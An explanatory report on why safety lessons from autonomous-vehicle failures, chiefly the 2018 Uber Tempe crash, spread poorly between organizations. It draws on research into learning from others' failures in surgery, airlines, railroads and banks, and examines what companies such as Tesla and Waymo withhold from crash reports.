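# Why lessons from autonomous system failures fail to transfer between organizations

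## What is a lesson from a failure, and how does it reach another organization?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts with little or no human direction at the time. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, some weapons, and AI models that carry out tasks on a computer. When one of these systems fails, the organization that built or ran it is usually best placed to find out why, since it holds the data and employs the engineers. Other organizations run similar systems and often have the same failure later. The failure can even recur within one company. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) notes that a Tesla using Autopilot drove under the side of a truck in a fatal 2016 crash, and that another Tesla model did the same in 2019. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system (Level 2 on the industry's scale)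 that steers and controls speed while a human must supervise.

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, though some definitions also count events that nearly did. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. The difference may be luck. In the crash described below, police calculated that the pedestrian needed to walk another 2.1 feet to clear the car. If she had, the software would have made the same errors, and probably nobody outside the company would have heard of them.

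A lesson is a statement of what failed, how it failed, under what conditions, and what would prevent it. A lesson transfers when another organization uses it, or when the same organization uses it for a different system, such as its next model. Reading a report of the failure does not count as transfer unless someone applies the lesson.

### The steps a lesson has to pass

Safety specialists in older industries have thought about this for decades. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association for safety and reliability research, collects several models that divide learning into stages. The typical stages are reporting, analysis, planning, corrective action and a check on whether the action worked. The most common confusion is between analysis and learning, and the guidelines state that "Analysis is not learning." An organization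 has learned a lesson only if something in the system or in someone's behavior has changed.

Those models mostly describe a single organization. To reach another organization, a lesson needs extra steps in the middle, where somebody releases it and somebody else picks it up.

| Step | What commonly stops a lesson there |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | Staff fear blame, or bonuses reward a clean record, so nobody reports it |
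| Someone investigates | The inquiry ends at the direct cause, often the person at the controls |
| Someone records the findings | The report omits facts or context; lawyers warn against a written trail |
| The organization releases the record | Trade secrecy, legal liability, military classification |
| Another organization finds it | Databases sort incidents into incompatible categories |
| The recipient judges it relevant | "That couldn't happen to us"; the description has lost its context |
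| The recipient acts on it | No budget, no clear owner, a vague recommendation |
| The recipient remembers it | Staff leave, records disappear, a new generation of the system replaces the old |

Some barriers act at more than one step. Fear of liability can stop a company from sharing a finished report, or from writing one at all. ESReDA describes companies whose lawyers advise against keeping an incident database, because police may seize it after an accident and find that managers knew of the danger. Even when a lesson is public and addressed to a named recipient, the recipient may not act on it. Its guidelines cite a study of Swedish railways in which almost one in five of the accident board's recommendations led to no corrective action. Some recipients thought the action was outside their mandate, and some recommendations were too imprecise to follow.

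Because a lesson must pass every step, small losses add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a lesson had an 80 percent chance of passing each of the eight steps and that the steps were independent. Its chance of reaching another organization would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. Real steps are not independent, because a notorious death gets more attention at every step than a minor collision does. The guidelines rest on case studies and expert experience, mostly from industries such as chemicals, nuclear power and rail, so they identify barriers without measuring how much each one matters for software.

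### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes without assigning blame.

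The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. A driver who braked hard within the next 3.5 seconds could have stopped in time. The software never labeled her a pedestrian. It first labeled her a "vehicle," then "other," meaning an unknown object, then alternated between the two, and later labeled her a "bicycle." Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It predicted that a newly labeled object would stay where it was, and that an object whose label had persisted for a moment would travel along its lane as a car or bicycle would. Uber also had not designed the software to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

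The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her then required hard braking, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to prevent violent braking at false alarms. Uber called this pause action suppression. The operator got no alert when it began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to soften a crash. The system instead sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

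The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched it off in autonomous mode. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. In autumn 2017 the company had also cut its crews from two people to one. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber's self-driving unit had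 no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

### From event to lesson

"Car hit pedestrian" is the bare event. Another developer can count it, but can do little else with it.

The NTSB went further in its formal finding of cause. It attributed the crash to the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's own crossing. But a developer whose operators never touch their phones could be reassured by the first line of that finding.

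A usable lesson has to include how the failure happened. Here, path prediction failed because the software discarded an object's history when its label changed. This became dangerous when the classifier could not settle on a label for something crossing traffic where the design did not allow for anyone crossing. Either keeping the history through every label change or treating a midblock crossing as a possible goal would prevent this, and Uber did both. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and worked with Volvo to keep the factory system running. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but simulating one known crash does little to show how the software would handle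 a different one.

Engineers at a rival company don't need Uber's source code to check whether relabeling an object in their own system erases its tracking history.

The explanation still doesn't cover why the label kept changing. In *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, a conference paper applying the Tempe lessons to driverless trains, Appicharla (2025) objects that the NTSB did not investigate the machine-learning algorithms or ask whether the training data had gaps. If this is correct, the public lesson helps developers handle a misclassification safely but not prevent one.

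### Where the Tempe lessons went

The early steps went unusually well. Nobody could overlook the death, Uber gave investigators detailed data, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB published its findings and dozens of supporting documents.

Pennsylvania and Arizona responded differently to the crash. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, issued guidance in July 2018, sixteen months before the final report. Members of the state's task force told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Under it, companies testing above 25 mph needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its general requirements, so as of November 2019 any other developer could still test there exactly as Uber had.

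The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require companies testing automated driving systems to submit safety self-assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. The NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) declined after 86. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and it considered voluntary disclosure the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. NHTSA had received and considered the lesson but disagreed about the remedy, so better circulation of reports would not have resolved this.

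Uber may have missed an older lesson altogether. After the 2016 Tesla crash, the NTSB found that the driver had relied too much on the automation, and it recommended that six makers of driver-assistance cars develop better ways to detect inattention. Uber's test vehicles fell into a different technical category, but the person in the seat had much the same job of watching a machine that seldom fails, which people do badly. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognized this risk. This is consistent with the lesson stopping at the relevance step, though it doesn't prove that anyone at Uber read the earlier report and dismissed it.

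Knowledge can also fail to spread within a single company. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorized dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and the operators routinely encountered real jaywalkers, but the software they supervised had no provision for them.

### Lessons about organizations

Macrae, who studies organizational risk at Nottingham University Business School, reviewed 48 public documents on the crash and sorted its causes into five groups: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (what people did or didn't know) and cultural. The technological group includes "hazard masking," Macrae's name for designs that hide a danger from the system itself, as erasing the tracking history did. It also includes "autonomy reliance," the decision to trust the experimental system with all collision avoidance while simpler braking was switched off.

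The organizational causes are just as specific. "Supervisory degradation" refers to the cut from two operators to one and the lack of routine checks on the remaining operator. "Governance gaps" and "competency limits" refer to the missing safety management system and the lack of staff responsible for operational safety. "Invisible automation" means that the operator got no signal that the car had detected a hazard and was holding back its response.

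Patterns at this level can apply to more organizations than a software fix. A drone maker or a hospital has no use for Uber's path-prediction code, but either might have a supervisor who cannot see what the machine is doing. Organizational lessons may also be easier to share, since a rule that somebody must review the operator video reveals no trade secrets. But few people would know how to carry out advice as vague as "avoid governance gaps", so the pattern should be shared with the concrete case. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one accident and partly on contested press reports. It cannot show how often organizational causes outweigh technical ones elsewhere.

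### Where the evidence comes from

Tempe is exceptionally well documented. Records of most other failures are less detailed and come mainly from three sources: crash reports, strike investigations and incident repositories. Crash reports range from full NTSB investigations to the short notices that companies must file under the Standing General Order, a 2021 US regulation. Strike investigations are military inquiries into attacks that went wrong, for instance by killing civilians. They show how knowledge of failure moves through a military, but not all of them involve machine autonomy, because most military drones are remotely piloted by a human crew that decides when to fire. Incident repositories, such as the AI Incident Database, are searchable collections covering many kinds of system. They make failures easier to find, but when an entry describes only the event, the reader has to work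 out the mechanism.

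## Do organizations learn from each other's failures?

The Tempe crash shows what happened to the lessons from one failure. To find out whether lessons usually reach other organizations, researchers have counted failures across whole industries and checked whether one organization's failure rate falls after others fail. Most of this research covers fields with long records, such as airlines, railroads, banks and hospitals. It suggests that organizations sometimes learn from each other, but the evidence is more limited than some summaries imply.

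### How the studies measure learning

Nobody can count lessons directly, so these studies infer learning from results. If an organization fails less often after a run of failures elsewhere, and nothing else explains the change, the researchers conclude that it learned. A common version of the calculation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (own past failures) + c × (others' past failures) + controls

Here p is the probability that the next flight or operation fails, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of failure. The constant a sets the starting level, and the controls account for other influences on risk, such as a patient's age or the year. If c is negative, failures elsewhere are associated with lower odds of failure here.

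Because the left side is a logarithm, each failure multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose c is −0.02 and other organizations have had 20 failures. Together, these failures change the log-odds by 20 × −0.02 = −0.4, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. A 3 percent risk would fall to roughly 2 percent.

The formula assumes that each failure lowers the odds by the same percentage, which can't hold for long. At the same rate, 200 failures elsewhere would cut the odds by 98 percent. Old failures also lose their influence. In *Learning from Complexity*, a study of US airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) got the best fit by counting accidents from one year ago in full, those from two years ago at two-thirds and those from three years ago at one-third, and ignoring anything older. Their model predicts accident rates instead of log-odds, and other models predict accident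 costs or a firm's survival, but the reasoning is the same.

### Surgeons and their colleagues

The most detailed estimate concerns individual surgeons. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons through 6,516 bypass operations in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009. The surgeons were using a fairly new technique that leaves the heart beating during the operation. A failure was a patient's death in hospital afterwards, which followed about 3 percent of operations. The model adjusted for the patient's condition, the hospital and the month. It also adjusted for the surgeon, in effect comparing each surgeon with themselves at other times.

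Each earlier death among colleagues' patients at the same hospital was associated with about 3.5 percent lower odds of death (a coefficient of −0.0354). Ten such deaths would correspond to about 30 percent lower odds. The estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 7 percent reduction per death to a very slight increase. Colleagues' successes had no detectable effect.

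Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19 percent higher odds of death for the next patient. KC and colleagues found no significant link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of later patients, which suggests that these surgeons were not simply taking on sicker patients. However, they could not rule out differences between patients that the hospital data missed.

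Their preferred explanation comes from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did. They therefore see a colleague's failure as avoidable and worth studying, and their own as bad luck. This explanation fits the results, but the data do not show what the surgeons thought, or whether they knew that their colleagues' patients had died.

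The study also reports that colleagues' failures help surgeons learn from their own, but the effect is modest. In the version of the model used to test this, a surgeon's own past failures are associated with worse results until colleagues at the same hospital have had about 66 patient deaths. All the surgeons in the state together had about 200.

The most relevant result for learning between organizations is that deaths at other hospitals had no statistically significant effect. This is only weak evidence that lessons did not spread between hospitals. At any moment, past deaths among a surgeon's own patients, colleagues' patients and patients at other hospitals add up to the state total, which is the same for every surgeon. The model adjusts for the month, and therefore for nearly all of that total, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect of deaths at other hospitals.

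### Companies and their competitors

Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study covers 1,781 airline-years (one airline observed for one year) from 1983 to 1997. Airlines averaged about four accidents or lesser events that affected safety, or could have, per 100,000 departures. Those with more such events in the previous three years later had slightly lower rates, which is evidence that they learned from their own experience.

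The evidence on learning from other airlines is much less direct. Haunschild and Sullivan's study used the total miles flown by the whole industry rather than a count of other airlines' accidents. This total had no significant effect across all airlines, but it did among those that flew many types of aircraft. For them, a doubling of the industry's total miles went with about two fewer events per 100,000 departures, when their average was only 2.8. An effect that large probably includes more than learning, and the study lists better technology and new regulations among the possible causes. Yet *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a broad review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), cites the study as showing that airlines learn from each other's accidents.

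Even airlines flying the same aircraft can respond differently. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

A railroad study addresses the question more directly because it includes other companies' accidents. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analyzed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate it would consider satisfactory given its own past and its peers' records. Railroads close to that level learned mainly from their own experience, while those far from it benefited less from their own experience and more from other railroads' operations and accidents.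 If this holds elsewhere, a company whose safety record looks normal has little inclination to study a competitor's crash, even when a good report is available.

Distance also affects how much organizations learn from each other's failures. *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) studied US commercial banks, using survival as the measure of learning. Failures and near-failures of other banks and of thrifts (savings institutions that mostly lend for homes) improved a bank's chances of survival more when they happened in its local market. A local failure is easier to hear about, and its causes are more likely to apply.

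### Which failures teach most

Kim and Miner also found that banks learned more from near-failures than from failures. Dahlin and colleagues explain that a failed bank disappears and people forget it, whereas people at a bank that recovers can still describe both the problem and the remedy.

Near misses don't always get this attention. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organizations that launch rockets and satellites learned more from failures than from successes and retained the knowledge for longer. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) gives Desai's example of two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. Insulation later broke off Columbia, which was destroyed with its crew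 of seven, and the investigation recommended 29 changes. The bank and shuttle findings are compatible because a bank near collapse is visibly in trouble, whereas NASA could treat the Atlantis flight as a success.

Having failures with varied causes also helps at least some organizations learn. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes of airline accidents into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across accidents was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, mainly among airlines with less varied fleets. Past accidents with a particular cause did not reduce later accidents with that cause, except when the accident had only one cause.

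One airline executive described two accidents at the same airline. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that its culture put on-time departures first, so both the pilot and the mechanics had been in a hurry. If the airline had seen only the first accident, it could easily have blamed the pilot, and another company that reads a single report could make the same mistake.

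Companies may also learn more from recalls they choose to make. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, examined all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by automakers selling passenger cars in the United States. Voluntary recalls reduced the number of later mandatory recalls more than mandatory ones did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to shallower learning when a regulator orders the recall. Another possible explanation is that a company that recalls its cars early leaves fewer for the regulator to order recalled. The study concerns companies' own recalls, so it bears only indirectly on whether a company would learn from a competitor's failure if it were forced to act on it.

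### Other explanations for a falling failure rate

A failure rate can fall for reasons other than learning from others, the most general being technical progress. If every airline buys planes with better weather radar, the industry's accident rate will fall while its cumulative number of accidents keeps growing. The two will be correlated even if no airline has ever read another's accident report.

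Researchers can adjust for the year, as KC and colleagues adjusted for the month, but this creates a new problem in an industry where every company sees every failure. For each company, others' failures equal the industry total minus its own. Adjusting for the year removes the total, which leaves only the company's own failures with the sign reversed. The model can therefore estimate only the difference between the effect of a company's own failures (b) and the effect of others' failures (c), not whether c is negative. One solution is to find companies that were exposed to different failures, which makes Kim and Miner's comparison of local markets more informative than a simple industry count.

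Regulators complicate the picture further, because they can order the same fix everywhere after an accident. Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*, identify four routes by which a railroad can learn from failures:

- it analyzes its own accidents;
- it imitates what other railroads did after theirs;
- it adopts recommendations that an outside agency drew from a particular accident;
- it follows rules that regulators based on patterns across many accidents.

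When a regulator orders a company to make a fix because of another organization's failure, that still counts as transfer. But a study that finds transfer through regulators does not show that companies would learn without them. This matters for automated driving, where the federal regulator declined to impose the main requirement the NTSB proposed after the Tempe crash.

Failed companies also drop out of the data. If 50 careful firms each have a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, and 50 careless ones each have a 20 percent chance, 11 percent of all firms should fail in the first year. After five years, most of the careless firms should be gone and the expected rate is down to about 7 percent, although no firm has learned anything. This is a particular problem for studies of survival. A bank usually fails only once, so researchers can't compare its failure rate before and after failures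 elsewhere. They have to adjust for whatever differences between banks they can measure.

People can also learn from others' failures inside an organization. KC and colleagues suggest that launch organizations may have improved after failures because they fired the managers responsible, while the remaining managers learned from watching. The organization would then improve even if nobody learned from their own mistakes.

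Finally, the counts can mislead. Haunschild and Sullivan found fewer pilot errors over time, but could not tell whether pilots had improved or investigators had become less willing to blame them. Recall counts can also mislead, because the timing of recalls partly reflects public relations. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *Study: Automakers Hold Recalls To Reduce Negative Attention*, an analysis of 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 found that automakers announced 73 percent of them in clusters, where each one attracted less attention.

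### Opportunity, motivation and ability

Dahlin and colleagues organize this research around three things an organization needs to learn: opportunity, motivation and ability. Opportunity means having information about failures and enough time to analyze it. Motivation is the willingness to devote attention and money to preventing the next failure. Ability is the skill and knowledge to change what the organization does.

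The opportunity to learn depends not only on access to reports but also on how easily people can connect causes with results. A faulty process often produces a good outcome, which the review calls a spurious success. Every trip on which Uber's software erased an object's tracking history and the car hit nobody was a spurious success, and the outcome would have given engineers no reason to investigate. A sound process can also end badly, as when a patient dies despite correct treatment. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of connecting causes with results helps explain why the risk of dying in a car or train accident fell so much over 25 years while hospitals made little or no progress on deaths from medical error.

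Publicity increases companies' motivation to learn from accidents. The review describes railroads that invested more in safety, for example by laying new track, when the press paid more attention to an accident. Blaming the operator tends to reduce that motivation because, as with the Tempe finding, it can reassure other companies. The blame can also be misplaced. Investigators had attributed 70 to 80 percent of one set of industrial accidents to operator error, but a re-examination put the share at 30 to 40 percent.

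This seems to conflict with the surgeon study, which proposes that people learn from others' failures because they blame the people involved. The explanation may be that surgeons and companies blame different things. A surgeon who thinks a colleague made an avoidable choice can make a different one, while a company that thinks a competitor failed because it was incompetent will conclude that it is already safe. None of the studies measured these beliefs in companies, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings.

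Differences in ability could explain why only some airlines seemed to benefit from the industry's experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with varied fleets are more likely to have departments that analyze industry data. A small drone company may receive the same accident report as a large one but have nobody who can test its own software for the fault.

The three categories help sort barriers, but the studies rarely separate them. Press coverage of an accident spreads information about its causes and threatens the reputation of every company that might have the same problem. If safety then improves, the opportunity to learn and the motivation to learn explain the improvement equally well.

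### Applying the method to self-driving companies

None of these studies measures learning between self-driving companies. In principle, the same model would work, with crashes per mile as the outcome and competitors' earlier crashes as the main explanatory variable. Researchers would need reliable mileage for each company and a record of which software version was running, since a company's past crashes may have involved software it has since replaced.

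The harder problem is the lack of data. KC et al. had data on 71 surgeons and about 200 deaths, and still could not precisely estimate the effect of colleagues' failures. A few developers with a small number of serious crashes would be a weaker test. Counting near misses would help, but only if companies recorded them the same way and released them. A more practical approach would be to take a specific lesson, such as the one about erased tracking histories, and check which other developers changed their software after the NTSB published it.

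## What do vehicle companies keep secret after a crash?

Outsiders can't check whether competitors have fixed a fault unless they know what the fault was. The NTSB published this information after the Tempe crash, but it investigates very few crashes. For most US crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, the main public record is a form that the company fills in under the Standing General Order, and the company can ask NHTSA to keep the most informative parts secret.

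### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of an order first issued in 2021, took effect on June 16, 2025. It binds only the companies it names. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. Car owners and independent dealers have no duty to report crashes.

A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Companies must report a crash within five calendar days of learning about it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems, such as those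 causing more than $1,000 of damage, by the 15th of the following month. They don't have to report less serious driver-assistance crashes. NHTSA has changed these thresholds, which complicates comparisons over time.

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, whether from the car's own data link, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the account. If it later receives important new information, it must file an update, but it doesn't have to look for such information. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Even so, some reports arrive late. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA announced an audit because numerous Tesla reports described crashes that had happened several months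 or more earlier.

A report gives the vehicle's make, model and year, the place, the type of road, the speed before the crash, what the vehicle hit and how badly anyone was hurt. It also includes a free-text narrative of what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that each report takes about two hours of work, made up of an hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer. That isn't enough time to investigate a software failure, and NHTSA doesn't expect companies to do so. It uses the reports as an early warning of possible defects and asks for more information when a crash looks important.

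NHTSA posts the reports on its website as spreadsheets, which it updates monthly. To protect privacy, it removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. The spreadsheets don't include near misses or mileage. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA declined to add either, partly because of the extra work for companies.

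### The three fields a company can withhold

Companies may claim that three fields contain confidential business information:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its designers approved it for;
- the narrative.

The 2025 amendment did not introduce these exceptions. According to NHTSA, it has limited confidentiality claims in this way since 2021.

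To claim confidentiality, the company ticks a box beside the field. For a narrative, it must also bracket the words it wants to protect. It then emails NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the request, a signed certificate, and versions of the report with and without the protected text. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a company can keep a whole narrative from the public until then.

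State governments can't see the withheld text either. The transport departments of Virginia and Texas were among those who commented on how NHTSA publishes the data, and NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from giving confidential material to states.

NHTSA's staff can read everything, and what they learn sometimes becomes public through a defect investigation. Crash reports under the order led the agency to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name, in October 2024. The public summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes a software function that failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded the system, and so didn't warn the driver properly. Any company with a camera-based system could test for that failure. But a defect investigation covers only a few selected problems, and this one took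 17 months.

### What an outside engineer loses

Without the software version, an engineer can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software, or whether a crash happened before or after the company fixed a fault. Without the field on operating conditions, the engineer can't tell whether the system failed in conditions it was designed for or someone used it where they shouldn't have. The narrative matters most because it is the only place where a company describes the sequence of events.

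Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, make a useful test, because Tesla first withheld the narratives and later released them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes each one. Three of the crashes look much alike without the narrative:

| Without the narrative | What the narrative added |
|---|---|
| July 2025: hit a fixed object at 8 mph, minor injury | The car had stopped and would not proceed. A remote operator took over and drove it up a curb into a metal fence |
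| September 2025: hit a fixed object at 6 mph, property damage | The automated system turned left into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain |
| January 2026: hit a fixed object at 9 mph, property damage | The safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove into a construction barricade |

A person was driving in two of the three crashes, but an engineer who read only the left-hand column would probably suspect that the software was bad at detecting obstacles. That may explain the crash involving the chain. A competitor that read the narratives of the other two would want to check what its own remote operators can see and when it allows them to steer.

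Even a full narrative usually leaves out what other developers would need to learn from the crash. Tesla's account of the chain doesn't explain whether the cameras missed it or the software detected it and ignored it. A similar account of the Tempe crash would have shown that the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle, but not that the software kept discarding her tracking history.

### Tesla's driver-assistance reports

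The largest gap in the public record concerns driver assistance. Lambert (2026) analyzed reports of driver-assistance crashes in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, published by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Tesla had filed about 85 percent of the industry's reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. It had withheld 99.9 percent of its narratives, and the other two fields on virtually every report. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost no narratives. As a result, the public cannot read roughly 85 percent of all the narratives companies have filed on these crashes.

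Tesla's share of the reports doesn't measure its share of the crashes. Lambert believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company. Some other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, and may never learn that the system was on, so their poor data can make them look safer than they are.

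Electrek's reporters have been trying to recover some of the redacted information by matching the reports to fatal crashes in local news. The reports still give the city, state, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time of the crash. The time is in Coordinated Universal Time, so a crash at 9 p.m. in Arizona appears as 4 a.m. The reporters convert it to local time, compare it with the time police gave, and check that the city, vehicle and death also match.

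When reporters match a federal crash report to a news story, they learn which crash the report describes and the circumstances in which it happened. They also learn that the driver-assistance system was engaged shortly before or during what the press had covered as an ordinary accident. The method depends on press coverage, so it works much better for deaths than for minor crashes. It also can't recover the software version or explain what the system detected, so a developer would still lack most of what it needs to prevent a similar crash.

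### The Washington Post suit and Tesla's partial reversal

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more of the withheld data. Tesla opposed the request, arguing that competitors could use the information to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software and that this would harm it financially, The Drive reports. A federal judge largely agreed, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that the hardware and software versions and the narratives were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, but did not accept that argument for the operational design domain because NHTSA had not shown what harm its release would cause.

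Tesla had by then been withholding its robotaxi narratives for most of a year. Electrek notes that every other operator of automated driving systems, including Waymo and Zoox, had supplied detailed accounts. Tesla changed its position in May 2026, and new versions of all 17 of its reports, covering July 2025 to March 2026, appeared with the narratives. Its later reports seem to be public too. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two crashes from the July filing. In both, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla.

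Electrek's account gives no reason for the change. The Post suit probably didn't force it, since the judge had just upheld the confidentiality of narratives. Tesla may have decided that the narratives would improve its reputation. In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a robotaxi that was standing still, and in a seventh, an SUV hit one that was moving forward at 2 mph. In five others, though, the automated system hit something stationary: the chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a curb and a parked tow truck.

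The new openness did not extend to Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, where Lambert found nearly all the narratives still withheld in September.

### Why companies don't share their data

Crash narratives contain only a small part of what companies know. Companies also have video, sensor recordings and internal analyses, including records of many near misses that never appear in a federal report. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) relayed accounts from former Tesla workers who labeled video from cars using Full Self-Driving. The workers described repeatedly seeing cars fail to avoid a construction zone or nearly strike children. These accounts are secondhand, but they illustrate how much a company's staff can see that other developers can't.

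Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people in the industry, from twelve organizations, about why companies keep such material private for *My Precious Crash Data*. The interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. Half of the participants worked for traditional vehicle manufacturers or suppliers, and half for organizations specializing in automated driving. Three had academic ties.

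All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One complained that many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly collect the same data. The interviewees did not think privacy was the main obstacle, since companies already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may serve as an excuse for not sharing.

The interviewees worried more about what competitors could infer from the data. The events a company selects show what it considers dangerous, and the format and labels give clues to its sensors and machine-learning system. The recordings also show where the system fails, and they can raise awkward questions about who was legally responsible. One interviewee's team found that a person lying on the ground was a good indicator of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, and used this to find such collisions in its data. That insight would help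 other safety teams, which is why a company might want to keep it secret.

Finding and labeling dangerous events is also expensive. One interviewee described an in-house labeling department of 600 to 700 people. Another called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to market.

Publishing more data might help less than expected, because the interviewees' companies made little use of what was already public. No interviewee reported using outside data on crashes or near misses to design vehicles. The companies used public datasets mainly for training, publicity and measuring performance. The public data may be too poor for design work, since it mostly covers ordinary driving, but companies may also trust only the data they collect themselves.

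Twelve interviews can identify reasons for secrecy but can't establish how common each one is. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and suspect these people were unusually willing to talk. The study covered only Western views and did not include observing anyone at work. The interviewees were mostly engineers and researchers, who may not know why executives or lawyers refuse a particular request.

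### Waymo's suit against California

Waymo publishes its crash narratives, but it has gone to court to protect more detailed information. Someone asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles for Waymo's application to deploy driverless cars and related correspondence. The department released a version with Waymo's redactions, which the requester challenged. In January 2022, Waymo sued the department to stop it from releasing the full text.

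Waymo argued that the hidden passages were trade secrets. They included how its cars handle emergencies and difficult roads, and how the company assessed collisions, including possible technical fixes. The court granted an injunction the following month, so the passages stayed secret.

Waymo published its descriptions of collisions but withheld its assessments of why they happened and how to prevent others. Even if every company published such descriptions, competitors would still lack most of the engineering information.

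### Testing the case for secrecy

Cost is a much stronger reason to keep large datasets secret than to keep crash reports secret. A company that pays hundreds of people to label recordings can reasonably object to giving the results to a competitor that paid nothing. The narrative in a crash report takes less than two hours to write, and the company has to write it for NHTSA anyway.

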